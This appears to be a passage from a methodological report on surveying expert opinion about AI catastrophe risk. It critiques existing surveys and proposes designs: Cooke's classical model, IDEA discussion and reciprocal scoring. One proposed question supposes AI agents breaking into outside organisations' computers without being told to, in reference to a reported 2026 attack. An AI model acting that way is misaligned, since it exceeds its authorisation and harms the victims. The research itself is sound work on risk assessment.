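A low rank in a survey doesn't mean that respondents think a risk is improbable. The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th of 33 risks over two years, which means only that they rated 29 other risks as more severe. They could have done so whether they put the chance of an AI disaster at 1% or 20%, so a low rank shouldn't reassure anyone.

Agreement can also mislead, because experts read the same papers and argue with the same colleagues. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then a group of n experts is worth only this many independent ones:

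n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If respondents' errors have a modest correlation of 0.1, surveys of 272 and 2,778 people each give about as much information as ten independent opinions. Published margins of error don't account for this correlation, so they make large surveys look far more informative than they are.

### Whether estimates of catastrophe carry information at all

The sceptical case is that these numbers don't measure a probability. If a change of format can move an answer by a factor of a million, the person giving it probably had no particular figure in mind. There is no base rate for AI catastrophes against which to check the estimates, and accuracy on short-range questions has not predicted who gives high or low ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. AI could contribute to both, but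 the pattern also suggests that each estimate partly reflects temperament. Specialists' estimates still differ from those of sceptical forecasters by a factor of more than 150 after the two groups have discussed the subject. The median answer in AI Impacts' surveys has stayed at 5% since 2016, despite developments in the field.

Defenders reply that governments have to act on some estimate anyway. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates already assume the risks are large enough to matter, usually without giving a number. He says experts and forecasters "might both be wrong", but an explicit estimate gives people something to disagree with. Grace and colleagues add that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most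 of the guesses aren't.

Defenders of these surveys can also point out that the answers vary sensibly with circumstances. In the panel's ninth round, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The comparison could be roughly right even if both figures are badly wrong, and governments can use it because they can observe the pace of progress. The estimates also don't need to be very accurate to matter. If an estimated 5% chance of extinction is ten times too high, the true chance of 0.5% still means an expected loss of about 40 million lives.

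The surveys show that many people who work on AI take the risk seriously, which wasn't obvious before. But governments can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 10%, so a policy that makes sense only if the risk is above 5% needs other evidence. A policy that makes sense at 0.1% is justified even if the sceptical forecasters are right.

### The checks applied to a 2025 survey

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. On average, the specialists gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030. The trade press reported the study under headlines such as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

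**Who answered.** Saeri's team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 (20%) took part. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks, so no response rate can be calculated for them. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Only nine respondents said they worked at a frontier AI company. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters fell as low as 34, for environmental harm.

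Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that organisations and governments "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". The estimates for the 18 risks above 10% therefore apply to a world in which nobody takes further precautions.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion of losses, or something less tangible such as a "total surveillance state". The average of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities therefore covers any of these outcomes, not only a million deaths. The first two thresholds are equivalent only if a life is worth US$100,000, but American regulators value one at more than US$10 million. A single hurricane can cause more than US$100 billion of losses. The scale also had a gap between US$10 billion, where "severe" losses stopped, and US$100 billion, so an expert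 who expected losses of US$50 billion had no correct answer.

Asking experts to divide probability among five levels also pulls their answers towards 20% for each level. This may be why they still gave every risk on the list, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even when they assumed that governments and companies would take precautions.

The percentages are means of the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues report that experts "diverge sharply" over the chance of catastrophe, so the medians are probably lower, perhaps by a lot. It would be wrong to combine the risks into one overall chance of catastrophe, because they overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under two of them). Eighteen independent risks of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results that way.

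**When people answered.** The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before the break-in at Hugging Face. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three. Three months is too short to reveal a trend, and the later answers weren't independent of the earlier ones, which the researchers had shown to the experts.

The five most severe risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. Rankings also change with the question. When experts chose the three risks they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years", overreliance on AI ranked eighth, though it ranked 20th by severity. The welfare of AI systems got low ratings, but the scale didn't cover harm to AI systems, and Saeri and colleagues caution that the low ratings don't mean the issue is unimportant.

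For a rough comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 62% chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or cost US$100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. That is lower than the Delphi average for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far easier threshold to meet than a million. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a forecast within an order of magnitude of 20% could be as low as 2%.

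The most useful result is probably the estimated effect of precautions. When experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%. The same people gave both figures on the same scale, so many of the problems above affect both similarly. But the question didn't specify which efforts, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another a licensing law.

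## How to design a survey of expert opinion on AI risk

Most of the faults described so far can be fixed, but nearly every fix takes more of respondents' time. Of the 1,302 people who started the World Economic Forum's latest survey, 28% had stopped by the questions on how one risk leads to another. Few people would finish a survey that included every fix, so a designer needs to know how much each one helps.

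### The list of risks

A survey should keep a core of perhaps a dozen risks and word them identically every year. Otherwise, changes to the other risks on the list can move a risk up or down the ranking, as happened to armed conflict in the Forum's 2011 edition.

A fixed list of risks will omit some, as the Preventive Priorities Survey's list for 2014 omitted Ukraine. To reduce such omissions, organizers can collect suggestions a month before the main survey, merge the duplicates, and list the most common ones beside the core items. This takes an extra round and some editing, but it works better than a write-in box, because other respondents never see what someone writes in the box.

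The survey should also have a rule for renaming risks. For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum changed "cyber espionage and warfare" to "cyber insecurity" and described the concept as broadly consistent. But a respondent could easily count ransomware under the new name and not the old one. In the year a name changes, a random half of respondents should get the old wording and the other half the new. If the answers differ noticeably, the renamed risk should start a new data series.

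### The question

Each question needs a defined event, a threshold, a deadline and a named source for deciding the outcome. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) suggests imagining an experiment or measurement that would give the answer, even if it isn't feasible, and describing it to respondents. It reports that writing clear questions is the most time-consuming part of most studies.

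Respondents should estimate the probability of the event and, separately, how large the harm would be if it happened, so that readers can calculate an expected loss. The drawback is that respondents have to answer two questions instead of one.

When a survey asks about risk with and without a policy, the answers may reflect the circumstances in which respondents expect the policy to be adopted, as well as its effects. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of asking how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with a mask mandate and how many without one. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, if respondents expect AI licensing laws only after a disaster, they may report a higher risk with licensing than without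 it. Karger and colleagues' solution is to ask respondents to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same.

One or two specialists should try the questionnaire first to find ambiguous wording. Any who have also helped with the test questions described below can't join the panel, which is a real loss in a field as small as AI safety.

### Showing base rates

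People forecast better when they start from a base rate. In research reviewed by fp21, untrained forecasters beat random guessing by 36%, and those with an hour's training beat it by 41%. Learning to use base rates and comparison cases seems to be an important part of that training.

Giving people a figure is less clearly helpful. In a competition sponsored by American intelligence agencies, according to fp21, statistical forecasts made only some of the people who saw them more accurate. In another experiment, participants with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and were less accurate as a result. A bad figure can also do harm, since groups that started from an overly optimistic one lost the benefit of working together.

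Base rates are harder to use in surveys on AI risk because the choice of base rate is disputed. No AI system has killed a million people, so a count of AI systems alone gives a rate of zero, while a count that includes other new technologies gives a different rate. A reasonable compromise is to have respondents answer privately, show them two base rates with the reasoning behind each, let them revise, and record both answers. On questions that resolve soon, the designer can show the base rates to a random half of the panel to test whether seeing them improves accuracy. Showing base rates and asking again roughly doubles the answering time for each question, so it is best to do this for only a few.

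### The panel

The same people should answer each time, as in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but keeping them is expensive. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2022 persuasion tournament's results, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Designers should expect to pay participants and recruit replacements every year. Comparing the replacements' answers with those of existing members also shows whether a long time on the panel has changed how members answer.

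The variety of experts on a panel matters more for accuracy than the panel's size. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues write in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020) that groups of 5 to 12 people usually produce better estimates than individuals, and that adding more people brings diminishing returns. For AI risk, a dozen machine-learning researchers would probably be less useful than a mixed panel that includes experts in biosecurity, computer security and economics.

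Credentials are a poor way to choose among candidates for a survey. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in a person's own subject. The most accurate people weren't among the colleagues whom participants had named as experts. This was one study with few questions, though it agrees with Tetlock's findings on political experts. Surveys should still record expertise, so that readers can see which kinds of experts are missing and whether specialists disagree with everyone else.

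### Test questions and Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by how well they answer test questions. It is called the classical model, and engineers and public health agencies have used it since the late 1980s. Experts answer some questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, alongside the questions that matter. For each quantity they give three numbers:

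- a low value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below it;
- a median, with an even chance either way;
- a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is above it.

These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts how many actually fell in each and calculates

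D = 2M × sum of s ln(s / p)

where M is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in an interval, and p is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent, and one near 0 means the expert's ranges are unreliable.

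An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

information = sum of p ln(p / r)

Here r is an interval's width as a share of the whole range the analyst considers possible. An expert who spreads probability evenly over that range gets an information score of 0, and more concentrated answers score higher. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and is zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off.

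In this invented example, three experts answer ten questions about percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, each gives the same range every time.

| Expert | Low, median, high | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight (cut-off 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 50% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.452 | 50% |
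| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. An ordinary average would have given C a third of the weight. Expert B's calibration is about half of A's, but B's answers are about twice as informative, so the two get almost the same weight.

The three patterns of hits come from Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They give a calibration score of about 0.01 for C's pattern, but their formula gives 0.002. They warn against taking small differences in calibration seriously, and suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good. In their version of the example, B's answers differed from A's only in four medians, which were exactly right. The model counts an exactly right median as falling in the interval below it, so B scored worse.

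Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions. The best are predictions in the experts' own field that resolve soon after the survey, and the worst are past facts from a neighbouring field. Test questions should have the same format as the survey's main questions, but many questions about AI risk are yes-or-no, and the classical model's version for that format requires far more test questions and has rarely been used. A survey can ask for quantities where possible, such as losses in dollars, and check the yes-or-no forecasts separately with the Brier score.

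When combining answers, the analyst should average the experts' whole probability distributions instead of only their low and high values. Cooke and colleagues describe two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely.

### Whether the weights work

About three quarters of the 530 experts in the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed were poorly calibrated by the 0.05 standard. The evidence that weighting experts helps is fairly good, although much of it comes from Cooke and his collaborators.

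Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies. That was an easy test, because they scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. Cooke and colleagues later used 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. Calibration was slightly worse than with equal weights, but the ranges were much more informative.

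To check whether good experts had just been lucky, they also shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts. The real panel's average calibration exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies. If skill made no difference, this would have happened in only two or three.

Weighting sometimes improves forecasts only slightly. When Hemming and colleagues applied the weights to the reef forecasts, the best weighting methods were about as well calibrated as equal weighting and gave narrower ranges. They concluded that improvement isn't guaranteed. They also had trouble finding questions that would resolve within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely.

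Forecasters can be tested on plenty of short-range questions about AI, since companies and researchers publish new figures all the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament hasn't settled whether skill at those questions carries over to estimates of catastrophe, and weighting its participants by accuracy wouldn't have favoured the worried or the unworried. A survey should therefore weight respondents by accuracy only for forecasts about the next few years, and print the equally weighted result beside the weighted one. For forecasts about 2050 or 2100, it should weight everyone equally.

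The method also limits how many people can take part. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing a questionnaire to many experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty. They prefer interviews or supervised meetings, which cost more. They also consider qualified analysts even harder to find than good test questions. An organisation that also wants to know how widespread a view is could run a large, simple survey alongside a panel of 20 to 50 people.

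### Discussion between rounds

Two experts can disagree because they know different things or because they read the question differently, and discussion can help with both. The oldest formal method is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and Saeri's team used for AI risks. Experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds. fp21 concludes that Delphi improves accuracy about as much as other group methods, most of which are quicker, and that the research on it is old and inconsistent.

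The reef study used a newer method called IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants first answer alone. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the reasons and evidence with a facilitator, and privately answer again. The analyst averages the second answers, so participants don't have to reach a consensus.

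Of the 76 people who began the reef study, 58 completed both rounds. Hemming and colleagues found that 44 of those 58 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of the 44 became more accurate overall. The eight groups' 80% ranges typically contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. The largest corrections usually came from people who had misunderstood a question. Because every group held a discussion, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from thinking about the questions again.

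Discussion had much less effect in the persuasion tournament, where few people changed their minds about extinction. Reef forecasters can look up last year's water temperature, but people arguing about AI in 2100 have no such figure to settle the matter. One round of discussion is probably worth including to clear up misunderstandings, but organizers shouldn't expect it to produce agreement. One tournament participant, who felt little connection to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, suggested teams of three to five.

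### Rewards when the answer comes too late

A prize for accuracy gives forecasters a reason to work hard, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. With reciprocal scoring, the organiser instead splits forecasters into two groups and pays them for how accurately they predict the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

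Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten short-range questions about things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win US$100 for being close to the truth, one for being close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and one by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the lottery group. When they scored the full range of each forecast instead of the middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding the truth, but still better than the lottery.

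This shows that people make an effort when the target is a good panel's forecasts. It doesn't show that the method works for questions that never resolve, because the superforecasters in the experiment could win a prize for matching the real outcomes. With a question about extinction, nobody in either group could win a prize that way.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all predict the same number of future pandemic deaths. The forecasters could win by all answering zero instead of researching the figure. Karger and colleagues argue that the problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the research, and if all participants expect careful research to lead to the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI risk, where careful people have reached very different answers. The median in AI Impacts'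 surveys has been 5% three times in a row, so a forecaster who wanted the prize could answer 5% without thinking about AI.

Collusion is another risk, and keeping team membership secret helps to prevent it. Someone who thinks the other team is biased also has a reason to copy the bias. For AI risk, it would be better to ask people for their own probability first, without a prize, and then pay them for predicting the other group's median. The published results need to label the two numbers separately, since the Forecasting Research Institute once confused a prediction about other panellists with a probability in its report.

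*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, also proposes using this kind of scoring to judge which explanations are insightful and which short-range questions are worth asking. That seems a safer use, because a bad choice of question does less damage than a bad estimate of extinction risk.

### Measuring the effect of the news

A survey can measure how much recent news affects its answers, though it can't stop respondents from thinking about the news. Instead of inviting everyone on the same day, the organiser can invite a random tenth of the panel each week for ten weeks. If an AI company announces a serious accident in the fifth week, comparing answers from before and after the announcement shows its effect. A follow-up six months later shows whether the effect lasted. The drawback is that results collected over ten weeks don't describe opinion on any one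 date.

Respondents should see the risks in random order, so that fatigue and earlier questions don't always affect answers about the same risks. The panel can also be split randomly in half, with each half getting a different wording, such as "AI causes over a million deaths" with and without a described scenario. The difference between the halves' estimates shows how much a vivid scenario raises them.

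Splitting the panel makes each result less precise, and one split per question is usually enough. Suppose 300 people answer and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With two versions, the averages have to differ by about 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With four versions, any two averages have to differ by about 6.4 points.

The World Economic Forum gives respondents a text box to explain their choice of the year's top risk. This is easy to add, and an analyst can count how many explanations mention something from the past month.

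### Publishing the answers and the score

Outsiders can check a survey only if they have the individual answers and the exact questions. Hanea and Nane were able to rerun 74 of 79 earlier classical-model studies and reproduce the scores because Cooke and others had kept and shared the data. But publishing answers creates a privacy problem in a small field. A colleague might recognise one of the few frontier-company employees in Saeri's survey from their job, country and age. The published file should use broad categories and leave out combinations that fit only a few people.

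Every year the organisers should also publish a score for all the questions that came due, including those the experts forecast badly, alongside the score that a forecast of no change would have received. Someone outside the organisation should judge the outcomes, because organisations that mark their own forecasts tend to be lenient. This costs little beyond that person's fee.

### One weak item rewritten

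The Forum asks respondents to rate the severity of "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" from 1 to 7, considering people, the economy and the environment together. A respondent who answers 5 could have in mind a likely wave of fraud or an unlikely catastrophe.

Here is one replacement, for a survey that closes in February 2027:

*What is the probability that a single incident beginning between 1 March 2027 and 28 February 2029 kills at least 50 people, and that a court, coroner or government investigation names an AI system's action or output as a cause in a report published by 28 February 2030? Exclude weapons used on a person's orders.*

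The extra year gives investigators time to finish. Without the last sentence, respondents might disagree about whether to count air strikes planned with the help of AI. Three judges, named before the survey opens, would settle disputed cases by majority vote.

No single question can cover the original item, so the replacement is a set:

| Purpose | Question | Answer | Settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
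| Test question | How many incidents will the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, add from April to June 2027? | Low, median and high values | July 2027 |
| Loss of control | Will AI agents break into an outside organisation's computers by February 2029, when nobody had told them to attack it, with confirmation from the developer or victim? | Probability | March 2029 |
| Economic harm | Will one incident caused partly by AI cost over US$1 billion by February 2029, according to a court, regulator or insurer? | Probability | February 2030 |
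| Deaths | The question above | Probability | February 2030 |
| Size of the harm | If such an incident kills at least 50 people, how many will it kill? | Low, median and high values | February 2030, if it happens |
| Catastrophe | Will AI cause over a million deaths within one year by the end of 2050? | Own probability, then a prediction of the other group's median | 2051, or by reciprocal scoring |

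A full survey would need about 15 test questions like the first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have met every condition of the second question except the date, so respondents could see that such an event had already happened.

The rewritten set takes far longer to answer. Asking six questions about each of the Forum's 33 risks would mean 198 questions, so the set suits a survey of AI risk alone, or one that asks each respondent about only a few risks. Replacing the old item would also break the series that began in 2024, unless a random quarter of respondents still got the old item.

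More seriously, the new questions leave out harms that are hard to count. AI might weaken people's trust in what they read, or concentrate power in a few companies, without causing any incident that a court or insurer would record. The old item at least let respondents consider such harms. A survey could add proxies, such as the share of people who tell pollsters they trust the news, but trust can fall for many reasons besides AI. A better option is to keep one open question about harms missing from the list and publish the answers without scoring them.
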